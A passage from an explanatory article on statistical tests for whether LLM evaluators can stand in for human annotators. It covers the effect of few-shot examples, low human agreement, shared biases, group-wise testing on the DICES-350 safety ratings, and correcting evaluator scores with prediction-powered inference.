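On loneliness, examples raised agreement for all 11 models tested, but none passed, so the pass count alone does not show the improvement. The three annotators agreed so closely that the margin was only 0.01. They evidently shared a precise standard that the guidelines did not fully convey, and five examples conveyed some of what was missing. On SummEval, examples lowered agreement for eight of the 11 models.

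Omar and colleagues also varied the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets, still with the guidelines in the prompt. In most cases, the result changed little beyond three to five examples, and only four verdicts changed after the fifth. The number mattered more for irony detection, and two Gemini models were still getting better at rating SOMOS's synthetic speech when they had fifteen examples.

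The verdict also depends on the test. On the nine datasets where the older annotator test was possible, the two tests gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. For irony detection, nine of the 11 models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the older one. Nobody knows which verdicts were right, because those datasets have no correct labels.

### Low agreement and shared errors

The margin grows with human disagreement, so an evaluator can pass too easily when people hardly agree. In the simulations, Omar and colleagues included an evaluator that gave random labels:

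| Alpha among the simulated annotators | How often the random evaluator passed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | never |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 6% to 12% |
| Below 0.05 | 62% to 92% |

They recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets fall below that level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16, including all five of these. The students who compared short stories had an alpha of 0.07, so a pass on their judgments would have been nearly meaningless.

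This test, like any test against the same annotators' scores, can't detect errors that the evaluator shares with them. Omar and colleagues simulated a shared bias by giving each item a tempting wrong label. More error-prone evaluators still passed only 2% of the time, which suggests that the test rejects most careless evaluators. But the simulation doesn't address an evaluator that makes exactly the annotators' mistakes, since replacing one of their scores with its own would change nothing.

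Evaluators that made fewer errors passed 100% of the time when they shared the annotators' bias, and 91% of the time when only the annotators had it. Avoiding a common human mistake therefore makes an evaluator slightly less likely to pass.

### Group-wise testing

A pooled test mostly reflects the larger group's views. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators who disagreed about the correct labels. Evaluators that followed the larger group usually passed, but those that followed a heavily outnumbered group rarely passed, even if they made fewer errors than the group's own members by that group's standard.

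The group-wise variant runs the same test separately within each group. The panels, the human agreement and the margin all come from that group's scores, so each item needs scores from at least three of the group's members. The user decides whether the evaluator has to pass in every group or only in certain ones.

Omar and colleagues ran this test on DICES-350, where 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. The researchers divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models, each using its best prompt, passed when all the ratings were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only in the group of 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

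This is weaker evidence of misalignment than it sounds. All the failures were narrow, and taking 13 tests makes a model more likely to fail at least one by chance. The Latinx annotators also agreed with each other more than any other group did (0.25), which may have made their test harder to pass. Still, three models failed in the same group, and the pooled test did not reveal this. A user whose evaluator will make decisions about people's messages should collect more ratings from that group.

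A user who has no group labels but wants to preserve the variety of human opinion can apply a stricter version of the test, in which an evaluator also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. This version needs far more data. In simulations with 300 items, an evaluator exactly as error-prone as the annotators passed only 52% of the time.

### Using the scores after a pass

An evaluator that passes is about as good as one more annotator from the same pool, but its scores may still be unsuitable as a replacement for human scores in a statistical comparison. Arawjo simulated studies that compared systems by running significance tests directly on an evaluator's scores. For many measures of agreement between numerical scores, false findings were most likely when the evaluator's agreement with people was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a very consistent evaluator has little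 random error, so even a slight preference for one system's style becomes statistically significant.

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-scored sample to correct the conclusion drawn from many evaluator scores. Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 chatbot replies an average score of 4.2. People also score 50 of these replies, chosen at random, and their scores average 0.3 points lower than the evaluator's for the same replies. The corrected average is 3.9, with an interval that includes the uncertainty from both samples. Comparing two chatbots requires human scores for replies from each, because the evaluator may score one chatbot 0.3 points too high and the other accurately.
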